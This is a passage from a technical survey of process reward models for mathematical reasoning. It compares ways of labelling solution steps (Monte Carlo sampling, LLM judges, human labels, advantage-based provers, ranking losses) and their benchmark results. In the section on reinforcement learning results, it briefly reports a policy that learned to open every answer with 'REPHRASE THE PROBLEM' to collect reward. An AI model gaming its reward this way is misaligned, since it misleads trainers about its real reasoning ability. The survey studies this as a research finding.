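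The search first tests the pens solution after step 2, where all eight continuations succeed. It then tests after step 3, where one succeeds, so it names step 4 as the first error. Each test applies the hard rule, so the result depends partly on luck. If the value after step 3 were 0.10, the search would stop at the right step about 43% of the time. An unlucky zero at an early midpoint is worse, because the search then moves to the wrong half of the solution and never returns. To reduce such errors, the team first sampled 32 solutions to each question and dropped questions with no right answers or no wrong ones.

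OmegaPRM keeps the continuations in a tree. Each tested prefix becomes a node, and each continuation from it is a new solution in which to look for an error. The method favours wrong continuations from prefixes that usually lead to the right answer, for much the same reason that Lightman and colleagues looked for convincing wrong-answer solutions. For a prefix with success rate c and a continuation of ℓ tokens, the preference is

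$$Q = 0.5^{\,1-c} \cdot 0.9^{\,\ell/500}$$

If all continuations had 250 tokens, the single failure after step 1 of the pens solution would score 0.87, and each failure after step 3 would score 0.52. A second term favours prefixes that the search has rarely visited. The selection excludes prefixes whose continuations all succeeded or all failed.

With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and step-by-step labelling produced 200,000. Binary search alone reduces the work by a factor of about four on a 16-step solution, so most of this 75-fold gain presumably comes from reusing continuations. The 75-fold figure does not account for the accuracy of the labels.

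The team trained PRMs on 1.5 million of these labels and used the scores as weights in a vote among 64 solutions. The paper's headline result is an increase from 51% to 69.4% on MATH for a Gemini Pro model, but unweighted voting alone reached 67.2%. Training the PRM on PRM800K gave 67.6%, and training it on the *Math-Shepherd* data brought no improvement over unweighted voting. The open Gemma 2 model scored 54.7% with unweighted voting, 57.2% with PRM800K, 57.4% with the *Math-Shepherd* data and 58.2% with OmegaPRM.

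### A label between the mean and the maximum

The entropy-regularised PRM of Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaces the average over continuations with a log-mean-exponential. If r<sub>j</sub> is 1 when continuation j reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, the label is

$$y = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\eta r_j}\right) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\left(1 - \frac{K}{N} + \frac{K}{N}e^{\eta}\right)$$

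As η approaches 0, this becomes the soft label, and as η grows without limit, it becomes the hard label. On the pens problem, η = 2 gives labels of 0.94, 1, 0.29 and 0 for the four steps, and η = 10 gives 0.99, 1, 0.79 and 0. Raising η from 2 to 10 therefore moves the label of the third step, which is wrong, from below 0.5 to above it.

The formula comes from a common form of reinforcement learning in which the policy receives a reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The label equals the highest reward, after subtracting this penalty, that any policy could achieve from the prefix. When η is small, the penalty is heavy, so the best policy stays near the original and achieves about the same average success rate. When η is large, the penalty is light,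 and the policy can shift towards whichever continuation works. Samples from the original policy are enough to compute the label, although it describes an improved policy.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 continuations per step and collected about 1.5 million step labels from each of two 7-billion-parameter models, one from Mistral and one from DeepSeek. They then trained PRMs that differed only in the labelling rule. In best-of-64 on MATH, the new labels gave 41.3% for the Mistral model, compared with 40.1% for hard labels and 39.7% for soft ones. For the DeepSeek model, the figures were 53.5%, 53.1% and 50.9%. They claim an improvement of 2 to 3% on MATH in the abstract, but the lead over hard labels in these main tests was between 0.2 and 1.2 points. The best η was 1 or 2 for MATH and 15 for GSM8K. The team compared the settings on the test problems, so tuning may account for some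 of this small lead.

The evidence is mixed on whether hard or soft labels work better. Hard labels usually did better in these best-of-N tests, especially with many candidates, but Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference. In the OmegaPRM paper, a model trained on soft labels classified individual steps with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Part of the disagreement may come from how each team combined the step scores. The MiPS team found that soft labels did better when each solution was judged by its highest step score, and hard labels did better when it was judged by its lowest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the lowest.

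## Qwen's comparison of three sources of step labels

Monte Carlo labels are much cheaper than human ones, but it is hard to tell from the tests so far how much they reduce accuracy, because the datasets also differed in size and in who wrote the solutions. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team trained the same base model on Monte Carlo labels, on labels from a language model acting as judge, and on the human labels of PRM800K. The model trained on human labels was the best of the three at finding errors and the worst at choosing answers.

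The team made this comparison after a disappointing first attempt at training PRMs. They had collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each from Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and labelled every step using eight continuations. PRMs trained on these labels scored 40.2% on *ProcessBench*, whether the labels were hard or soft. A PRM trained on the much smaller PRM800K scored 56.5%.

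### One base model, three sets of labels

Every PRM in the comparison started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. The team gave it a two-layer scalar head and trained it with cross-entropy on hard labels and squared error on soft ones. They removed all steps after the first one labelled 0, for the same reason that Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first mistake.

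The Monte Carlo labels and the judge's labels covered the same 860,000 solutions. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model prompted to analyse each paragraph in turn, recalculate where necessary and stop at the first error. The team took about 264,000 training samples from PRM800K after removing those that overlapped with the test set. They also trained a fourth PRM on the *Math-Shepherd* data.

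| Source of labels | Training samples | *ProcessBench* F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Humans, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| None (majority voting) | – | – | 66.2 |

Comparing the Monte Carlo labels with the judge's isolates the effect of the labels, because nothing else differs. The human labels are for different solutions, written by GPT-4 and partly selected by Lightman and colleagues for convincing mistakes. This selection may explain some of the human labels' ten-point lead over the judge's. PRM800K contains only MATH problems, and the lead was largest on MATH, at 13 points, but it was still 11 points on OlympiadBench and 8 on Omni-MATH, both harder benchmarks.

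The judge scored 61.2% on *ProcessBench* when prompted directly, about 15 points more than the PRM trained on its labels. The judge is ten times as large and writes out an analysis, while the PRM scores each step without writing one.

The two accuracies combined in the F1 score show that the PRMs failed in different ways. The table gives these accuracies for the easiest and hardest collections.

| Source of labels | GSM8K, faulty | GSM8K, faultless | Omni-MATH, faulty | Omni-MATH, faultless |
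|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 62.3 | 91.2 | 12.1 | 54.4 |
| Judge, Qwen data | 44.0 | 99.0 | 22.3 | 95.4 |
| Humans, PRM800K | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.3 |

On GSM8K, the Monte Carlo labels gave the best PRM of the three. On Omni-MATH, the same PRM flagged an error in nearly half of the error-free solutions, probably because completers often fail on hard problems even from a correct prefix, so some of the training labels mark correct steps as wrong. The PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data, which also uses Monte Carlo labels, had the opposite problem. It accepted 95.0% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors. The judge's labels also produced a PRM that rarely raised a false alarm but missed most errors or put them at the wrong step.

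### Why the two tests disagree

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to best-of-N counting any solution with the right final answer as a success. They sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, checked by hand some that reached the right answer, and found faulty steps in a substantial share, especially on harder problems. A PRM that correctly gives such a solution a low score may then choose one with a wrong answer.

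Suppose the pens problem has only two candidate solutions, the one with cancelling errors, which reaches $27, and the one that ends in 36 − 9 = 25. A PRM that judges correctness well might score the first three steps of the $27 solution at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, for a product of 0.005. The solution that ends in 25 gets 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.05, or 0.047. The PRM therefore picks the wrong answer and gets no credit, although both scores are reasonable. It would have gotten full credit if it had overlooked the cancelling errors.

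The team tested PRMs on the 521 *ProcessBench* solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. Averaged over the four collections, the PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the error in 3.8% of cases, and the PRM trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. Every PRM from other developers averaged below 28%. These averages are rough because GSM8K has only seven such cases, but the gap was similar on Omni-MATH, which has 259 (1.2% and 28.2%).

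The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the best-of-8 half of the reversal is weak. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels averaged one point higher than the one trained on human labels across seven benchmarks, and more than two thirds of that lead came from one of them, Minerva Math. The order also depends on how the step scores are combined, since using the lowest score instead of the product raises the PRM800K model from 64.9% to 65.6%. It is safer to conclude that best-of-8 barely distinguishes these PRMs, while *ProcessBench* separates them by up to 16 points.

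### PRMs that judge the answer

The lowest step score largely determines a solution's score, whether that score is the product or the minimum of the step scores, so Zhang and colleagues checked where the lowest score fell. For four of the open PRMs, including the original *Math-Shepherd* model, it fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually states the answer, so these PRMs were in many cases ranking solutions by their answers, as an ORM does. The team attributes this to developers optimizing PRMs for best-of-N alone.

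The labels could produce the same pattern without such tuning. In the table of values for the pens solution, the lowest value is the 0.00 after "The answer is 25", one step after the error. A PRM that estimated value perfectly would show this pattern on many wrong-answer solutions, because the chance of recovery only disappears once the answer is written down.

The team also tested an actual ORM with 72 billion parameters on *ProcessBench*, giving it each prefix as if it were a complete solution. It scored 38.9%, beating seven of the ten smaller PRMs in the comparison. Its size probably helped, but the result suggests that many PRMs of the time were no better at judging steps than a model trained to judge answers.

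### Consensus filtering

A Monte Carlo label is wrong when the completer repairs a mistake or fails on a hard problem, while a judge mislabels a step by misreading it. Because these causes differ, the two sources are unlikely to place the first error at the same wrong step by accident. The team's method, *consensus filtering*, keeps a solution only if both sources agree on where the first error is, or that there is none.

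On the pens problem, one of the eight continuations after step 3 reached $27, so the hard rule marks step 4 as the first error. A competent judge would mark step 3 instead, so the filter discards the solution. If all eight continuations had failed, which happens about 43% of the time, both sources would mark step 3 and the solution would stay in the training set.

About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter. A PRM trained on that 40% did much better on *ProcessBench* than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The PRMs differed only marginally in best-of-8.

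Monte Carlo labels usually show no error in a solution that reaches the right answer, even if one of its steps is faulty. If the judge finds the error, the two sources disagree and the filter discards the solution. The PRM therefore has to learn what errors look like almost entirely from solutions with wrong answers.

### Why hard labels did better after filtering

The team built a larger set of 3 million solutions to compare hard and soft labels, and the filter reduced it to 1.5 million. The two kinds of label gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels gave substantially better results on both tests afterwards.

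Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference before. They give two reasons why soft labels are worse. A step is either correct or incorrect, so giving a correct step a label below 1 makes it harder for the PRM to separate right from wrong. Eight continuations also give only a crude estimate of the fraction.

Another reason is probably that the filter checks only the position of the first error. If a step comes before that position, the filter confirms that it is correct and that its hard label of 1 is right, but leaves its soft label unchanged. After filtering, hard labels are therefore close to labels of correctness, while soft labels still estimate value. For example, if only one of eight completions from a correct step on an olympiad problem succeeds, squared error trains the PRM to output 0.125 for that step. With a cut-off of 0.5, the PRM would mark the step as an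 error.

The team also varied how many of a step's eight continuations had to succeed for the step to get a label of 1, from one to seven, using the unfiltered 3 million solutions. Performance on both tests fell as the requirement rose, so the best rule was to count a step as correct if any continuation succeeded. This may seem surprising, because that rule gives a wrong step a label of 1 whenever a sampled continuation repairs the mistake.

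A stricter rule, however, mislabels more correct steps. If a correct step in a hard problem has a value of 0.3, it gets a label of 1 in 94% of samplings when one success is enough and in 19% when the rule requires four. For the wrong third step of the pens solution, with a value of 0.1, the figures are 57% and 0.5%. The stricter rule therefore produces fewer false 1s but more false 0s, and the result suggests that the false 0s did more harm in this data. A false 0 also does more damage than a false 1 because the team removed everything after the first 0, so one false 0 early in a solution deletes all the correct steps that follow.

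### The released models

The team released two PRMs trained on filtered hard labels, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. They scored 73.5% and 78.3% on *ProcessBench*, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4o prompted to act as a judge. The highest score was 87.9%, from o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. In solutions that reached the right answer, the smaller PRM found 53.9% of the errors and the larger one found 58.1%, so what they learned from failed solutions partly carried over.

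In best-of-8, the smaller PRM averaged 67.6% and the larger one 69.3%, both above majority voting at 66.2%. A PRM with good enough labels can therefore improve on both tests. But when the smaller PRM chose among solutions from a stronger policy, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was right 69.9% of the time, slightly less often than majority voting at 70.2%.

Best-of-N scores are a poor measure of how well a model judges steps, as a comparison with the 72-billion-parameter ORM shows. The ORM averaged 68.9% in the same best-of-8 test, only 0.4 points below the PRM of the same size, although the two were 39 points apart on *ProcessBench*. When this PRM chose each next step from eight candidates, 66.6% of the solutions were right, compared with 66.5% when the ORM chose among eight finished solutions by the same policy. The team points out that a step can be correct without leading to the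 answer, and that value models may be better suited to search.

### Correcting labels without a large judge

Consensus filtering depends on a strong judge and discards more than half of the data. With SCAN, Ding and colleagues tried to get better labels from the completer alone by adjusting soft labels for the completer's success rate on each problem. SCAN also saves computation by sampling continuations only for solutions that reach a wrong answer on problems the completer usually solves. Solutions that reach the right answer on those problems enter the training set with every step labeled correct.

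Ding and colleagues checked the method on the human-labelled *ProcessBench* solutions. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer, the share of noisy samples fell from 51.8% to 29.4%, and with a Llama model it fell from 56.2% to 19.1%. A PRM trained on 101,000 samples from a completer with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.8% on *ProcessBench*. Adding 97,000 samples from two other completers raised this to 59.1%. They give 19.9% as the starting point, which is the base model's score as a prompted judge, so the 56.5% scored by the PRM trained on PRM800K is a fairer comparison.

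SCAN's lead over human labels comes entirely from the easier problems. Its best PRM scored 80.9% on GSM8K, compared with 68.2% for PRM800K, but 45.9% on OlympiadBench, compared with 50.7%. It passed just over half of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, so it still has the main weakness of Qwen's Monte Carlo model. In a check of 60 cases, it correctly judged 15 of 20 calculation errors, but 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect errors in solutions that reach the right answer.

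SCAN can be combined with a judge. With 100,000 samples and QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, as the judge, ordinary Monte Carlo labels gave 52.5% on *ProcessBench* and SCAN's labels gave 60.8%. In best-of-8, SCAN's best PRM matched Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at 70.1%, although it scored 14 points lower on *ProcessBench*. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the judge's labels, which identify the exact step, while Monte Carlo labels mainly show whether a solution is good overall.

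*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* handles repaired mistakes by using a language model to check whether a later step in each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the pens problem, the only successful continuation after step 3 corrected the 25, so the count of successes drops from one to zero and the hard label correctly becomes 0. Spotting an explicit correction is easier than judging the mathematics, and a 7-billion-parameter judge did about as well as one twice its size.

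This correction can't help when the completer fails from a correct step. For such cases, the method trains a PRM, scores every step with it and replaces the label y with the PRM's own score r wherever the two differ by more than a threshold δ:

$$y_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r - y| > \delta \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It then retrains the PRM on the new labels and repeats this for three rounds, with δ falling from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. If a correct step has the label 0 and the PRM gives it 0.8, the label becomes 0.8. If the PRM gives it 0.2, the label stays at 0 in the first round.

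With 128,000 solutions, the *ProcessBench* score rose from 30.4% with ordinary hard labels to 44.3% after the correction for repaired mistakes, and to 57.4% after the three rounds. In one example, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on ordinary labels gave this step a score of 0.89, and the final PRM gave it 0.36.

The second stage relies on the team's argument that few labels are still wrong after the first, so a strong disagreement between the PRM and a label probably means that the label is wrong. This seems optimistic. With the same completer and judge, the corrected labels agreed with human ones from PRM800K only 69.3% of the time, up from 66.5% before the correction. Replacing labels with the PRM's own scores could also reinforce its mistakes. The large gain on *ProcessBench* suggests that this didn't happen often here, but the team tested only base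 models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Other ways of producing labels have also improved on Monte Carlo sampling. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) favours steps that move a model towards the known answer, and reports higher scores than Monte Carlo labels give on all four *ProcessBench* collections. *ScalePRM* (2025), which needs no known answers, samples 16 analyses of each solution from a judge and creates training data from their agreement on each step.

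### ProcessBench scores since then

The comparison in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) has the highest PRM score among these later works. The paper's generative verifier reads the later steps of a solution, and its own verdicts on earlier ones, before judging a step. The table combines the paper's results with the others in this section.

| Model | Type | *ProcessBench* F1 |
|---|---|---|
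| o1-mini | prompted judge | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | step classifier | 78.3 |
| GPRM-14B | generative verifier | 75.8 |
| GPRM-4B | generative verifier | 74.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | generative verifier | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | step classifier | 73.5 |
| ScalePRM | generative verifier | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 61.9 |
| SCAN | step classifier | 59.1 |
| Noise-aware PRM | step classifier | 57.4 |
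| Classifier trained on PRM800K | step classifier | 56.5 |

The larger Qwen model of January 2025 still has the highest score of any PRM in this table. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues leave both released Qwen models out of their comparison. They claim a 5.4-point lead over a verifier that scored 70.4%, but GenPRM-7B is only 1.5 points behind their model in the same table. Their GPRM-14B does better on the hardest problems, scoring 75.3% on Omni-MATH compared with 71.1% for the larger Qwen model, which is five times its size. It trails that model overall mainly because of GSM8K. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* also found a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM strongest overall among the PRMs it compared.

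Differences of one or two points in this table mean little because the test procedures vary. For example, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) chooses the threshold and the way of reading the scores separately for each model, including whether to use the change in score from the previous step. Today's best language models can probably score higher than o1-mini's 87.9%, since o1-mini dates from 2024 and none of these comparisons includes a frontier model from 2026.

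## Process advantage verifiers and the reward for progress

Zhang and colleagues think a PRM should judge whether a step is correct, so they consider it a flaw that value gets into Monte Carlo labels. Three months earlier, Setlur and colleagues at Google and Carnegie Mellon had argued nearly the opposite, that a PRM should help a policy reach right answers and so should credit a step for its advantage, or *progress*. They call a model that predicts the advantage a *process advantage verifier* (PAV).

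The Monte Carlo counts for the pens solution were 7, 8, 1 and 0 successes out of eight. If the completer solves the problem from scratch six times in eight, each step's advantage is its count minus the count before it, starting from six.

| Step | Success rate before | Success rate after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 36 | 6/8 | 7/8 | +1/8 |
| The discount is 9 | 7/8 | 8/8 | +1/8 |
| 36 − 9 = 25 | 8/8 | 1/8 | −7/8 |
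| The answer is 25 | 1/8 | 0/8 | −1/8 |

A difference between two counts is noisier than either count. If the true values before and after the first step are 6/8 and 7/8, the advantage is 0.125, but with eight continuations per prefix the standard error of the difference is 0.19. With the 20 continuations per prefix that Setlur and colleagues used, it is still 0.12. They trained their verifiers on more than 300,000 prefixes for each policy, which should average out some of this noise.

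### Why value can mislead a search

The argument starts from *beam search*, which maintains a fixed number of unfinished solutions. It samples several next steps for each and keeps only the highest-scoring results. Suppose a weak policy has begun the pens problem in two ways. One starts with "12 × 3 = 36" and has a value of 0.60. The other starts with "A quarter of 3 is 0.75" and has a value of 0.30. The table shows three possible next steps, with invented values.

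| Next step | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Value + 0.5 × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pens cost $36 without the discount | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.600 |
| 36 is also 6 × 6 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| Each pen costs $2.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.600 |

If the beam has room for two candidates, ranking by value keeps the idle step and the distracting one and drops the only step that helped. The two it keeps score well because of the prefix they started from. Adding half the advantage to each step's value puts the helpful step back in the beam. This problem would not arise if the beam could hold every candidate.

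### The prover

The last column measures progress under the same policy that writes the solution, called the *base policy*. Setlur and colleagues measure it under a different policy, the *prover*. With π as the base policy and μ as the prover, the score of a step is

$$V^{\pi}(p_t) + \alpha\left[V^{\mu}(p_t) - V^{\mu}(p_{t-1})\right]$$

The weight α sets how much progress counts compared with value.

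In reinforcement learning, using the base policy as its own prover adds no new signal. The score becomes (1 + α)V<sup>π</sup>(p<sub>t</sub>) − αV<sup>π</sup>(p<sub>t−1</sub>). The subtracted term is the same for every step the policy could take from the prefix p<sub>t−1</sub>, so it does not affect how those steps compare. The other term is the ordinary outcome signal multiplied by a constant.

A very weak prover fails from almost every prefix, and a very strong one succeeds from almost every prefix. In both cases the value hardly changes from step to step and the advantage is close to zero. A *best-of-K prover* illustrates this. It samples K solutions from the base policy and succeeds if any is correct, so its value is 1 − (1 − V<sup>π</sup>)<sup>K</sup>. The table shows a step that raises the base policy's chance of success from 10% to 20%.

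| Prover | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best-of-32 | 0.97 | >0.99 | 0.03 |

The right K depends on how hard the problem is. If the step instead raised the base policy's chance from 50% to 60%, the advantage would be 0.10 under the base policy but only 0.04 under the best-of-4 prover.

The formula also shows that a best-of-K prover adds no information beyond what the base policy already contains. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with cross-entropy to predict the base policy's success rate, then calculated the prover's values from the model's output. With these provers, the combined score reweights two ordinary value estimates, one before the step and one after it.

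### Which provers help, in theory

Setlur and colleagues call a good prover *complementary* to the base policy. It must distinguish between the steps that the base policy might take, and its preferences must not conflict too much with the base policy's own advantages. Their theorem expresses this as a lower bound on how much one training update with learning rate γ improves the base policy:

$$\text{gain} \gtrsim \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{s\sim\pi}\big(A^{\mu}(s)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s)\,A^{\pi}(s)\big]\Big]$$

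The variance measures how sharply the prover distinguishes the steps, and the product is negative when the two policies disagree about them. For problems that the base policy rarely solves, a best-of-K prover increases the variance by a factor of about K² and any misalignment by a factor of at most K. The bound doesn't require the prover to be stronger than the base policy.

The theorem assumes that the learning rate is small, that the policy stores a separate probability for every step at every prefix, and that training uses the exact values of all possible steps. Under these conditions, as the paper acknowledges, rewarding the prover's advantages has the same effect as rewarding its values, so the theorem can't support rewarding progress rather than value.

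The variance term is also doubtful. Suppose the base policy succeeds 1% of the time after either of two steps, while the prover succeeds 90% of the time after one and 10% after the other. The variance of the prover's advantage is large, but moving the base policy towards the step after which the prover succeeds more often doesn't raise the base policy's chance of success at that point. The proof appears to reverse a sign when it combines two inequalities, and its last lines have a minus sign where the line before implies a plus. A direct calculation for small learning rates gives the variance of the base policy's own advantage instead of the prover's. A prover that distinguishes sharply between steps may still help over many updates, if the base policy later learns to use the better prefix, but a bound on a single update doesn't show that.

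The better support for complementary provers is experimental. In a toy task, a small network had to produce a ten-token sequence containing a hidden five-token pattern. A parameter set the prover's strength, and the base policy started at 5. Training with a prover of strength 10 reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, while outcome rewards alone were ineffective. Only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped.

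### Results in search

For the main search experiments, the team fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. Each model served as a base policy, with its own best-of-4 version as the prover. Beam search sampled three next steps for each unfinished solution and ranked them by the combined score. It then chose among the finished solutions using only the value estimate.

With the same computing budget, this was more than 8 percentage points more accurate than letting an ORM choose among complete solutions. The abstract says it was 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient, but the results section gives a factor of 5 for the largest model and 10 for the other two, measured by the computation needed to match an ORM choosing among 128 solutions. Part of the gain comes from searching step by step, so beam search on value alone is a fairer comparison. The combined score was still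 8 times as efficient as that for the 9-billion-parameter model.

As the theory suggests, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32 for the smallest model. When the three models served as provers for one another, the 27-billion-parameter model gained more from the 9-billion-parameter one than from itself.

### Results in reinforcement learning

Before this work, automated PRMs had improved reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2% over ORMs. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned the two smaller Gemma models on the models' own correct solutions, then trained them with the combined score as a reward for each step. Accuracy rose by 11 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 15 points for the 9-billion-parameter model. Both gains were over 7 points larger than with outcome rewards alone. Training with outcome rewards needed about six times as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

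The smallest model, as it was before reinforcement learning, was the best prover for both, although the policies in training soon became stronger than it. The resulting models were also more likely to find at least one right answer in many attempts. With 64 or more attempts, the small model trained on outcome rewards was less likely to do this than before its reinforcement learning, which suggests that its solutions had become less varied.

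When the prover's advantage was replaced with its value, the policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong prover usually succeeds after that line, so the line earns a high reward. One model trained this way was asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 could form. It set up the right formula but gave 104,005 instead of 12,650.

These results don't guarantee that training converges to the best policy. The proof in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* covers training that maximizes the sum of the advantages. That sum depends only on the outcome and the starting value, so the prover would make no difference on average. PAV training instead credits each step only with its own progress. This lets the prover influence training, but a step can then receive a bonus for progress that the base policy never turns into a right answer. *Agentic In-Context Learning*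 (2026) similarly finds that the optimal behaviour is determined by total process reward rather than isolated step scores. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) instead rewards states that are likely to occur in successful attempts, and proves that an optimal policy for this reward is also optimal for the outcome.

### A failed replication on a hard task

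Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested progress rewards on a task that the base policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solves. Progress rewards should be most useful here, because outcome rewards give the model nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. The model receives a list of the connections in a graph with ten arms of ten nodes each, and must write the path from the centre to the end of a given arm.

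Prakash and Buvanesh found that progress rewards didn't help. When the prover was the best-of-4 version of the base policy, every value was zero, and so was every advantage. They then trained two better provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the graphs. These gave non-zero advantages for 50 to 60% of steps, but the policy's success rate stayed at zero, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters. Adding easier graphs to the training data let the policy solve the task with outcome rewards alone.

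They suspect the provers were poorly aligned with the policy. They used the best-of-4 version of each prover, so the provers may also have been too strong. If the weaker one had the same 65% chance of success on every graph, its best-of-4 version would succeed 98.5% of the time.

Progress rewards worked on small graphs, where the base policy started at about 20%, but so did every other method in the comparison. The failure is therefore probably not a simple programming error. However, the test used one small model, and the researchers wrote their own code because no official code was available. They also estimated values from fresh continuations instead of using a trained verifier. The test shows that it is difficult to find a suitable prover for a policy that always fails, but it doesn't establish how well the mathematics results replicate.

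### PQM and the ranking of steps

*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) also starts from changes in value, but its *Process Q-value Model* (PQM) learns only how a solution's steps should rank by value, without trying to measure the changes. It needs only labels for which steps are correct, not a prover or success rates.

The order follows from a simple argument. Suppose a policy takes a correct next step 90% of the time, and succeeds with probability 0.8 after a correct step and 0.1 after a wrong one. Its value before the step is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A correct step raises this by 0.07 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.63. Li and Li conclude that values rise slowly through correct steps, and that the values of wrong steps are far below the starting value and keep falling. The pens solution fits this pattern, with values of 6/8 at the start, 7/8 and 8/8 after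 the correct steps, and 1/8 and 0 after the others.

Their theorem assumes an ideal policy that is much more likely to continue a correct prefix correctly than to make a mistake, and more likely to succeed from a correct prefix than from a wrong one. To check this, they used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to sample 32 continuations per step on 256 solutions. Success rates were generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones. The proof also makes a stronger simplification by treating all correct prefixes of the same length as equally promising. This implies that every correct step makes progress, even one that only restates the question.

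PQM outputs an unbounded score Q for each step, and a sigmoid converts it to a probability. Let C be the number of correct steps, c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub> and so on their positions, and W the set of wrong steps. The starting score Q<sub>c<sub>0</sub></sub> is fixed at 0. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{t=0}^{C}\log\frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}e^{Q_{c_q}} + \sum_{w\in W}e^{Q_w+\zeta}}$$

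Each fraction compares one correct step with the starting point, the earlier correct steps and all the wrong ones. The loss falls when later correct steps score higher than earlier ones and when wrong steps score lower. The margin ζ raises the scores of wrong steps inside the loss, so the loss is small only when those scores are well below the rest. On the pens problem, scores of 1, 2, −3 and −4 give a loss of 1.63 with ζ = 4. Lowering the last two to −6 and −7 reduces it to 0.48. Without a margin, the same change reduces the loss only from 0.41 to 0.36, so training does little to widen the gap.

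The loss does not rank the wrong steps against each other. The training data came from *Math-Shepherd*, and Li and Li treated every step after the first error as wrong, which makes those labels unreliable. A version of the loss that also ranked the wrong steps generally did worse.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a scalar head and compared the loss functions using best-of-128 selection on 500 MATH problems, scoring each solution by its lowest step score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

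| Policy | ORM | PRM, cross-entropy | PQM, ζ = 2 | PQM, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 38.2 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 28.2 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 43.2 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 11.6 points is for Llama with ζ = 2, a setting that did worse than cross-entropy for the other two policies. The gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since the cross-entropy PRM was only 2.4 points better than a single Llama solution. With ζ = 4, PQM beat cross-entropy for all three policies, by 2.0 to 8.0 points. In a separate comparison on slightly less data, removing the margin ζ reduced the MetaMath result from 44.6% to 36.4%. In beam search, PQM beat cross-entropy by about 5 points for both policies tested.

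In one worked example, the first mistake in a solution to x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 is in step 4. At that step, the cross-entropy PRM's score falls from 0.85 to 0.63, while the score from PQM, which is trained with the ranking loss, falls from 0.48 to 0.004 after the sigmoid. PQM's larger drop makes the error obvious, but all three correct steps before it also score below 0.5, so the usual cut-off would wrongly flag step 1. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* therefore has to choose a separate threshold for PQM on *ProcessBench*. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the ranking loss as one of its three training objectives, alongside cross-entropy and squared error.

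### Progress without correctness

One objection to rewarding progress is that a true but redundant step gets no reward, while a false step can get a large one. In the solution with cancelling errors, the first false step might lower the value from 0.90 to 0.10 and the second might raise it to 0.95, giving the second an advantage of +0.85.

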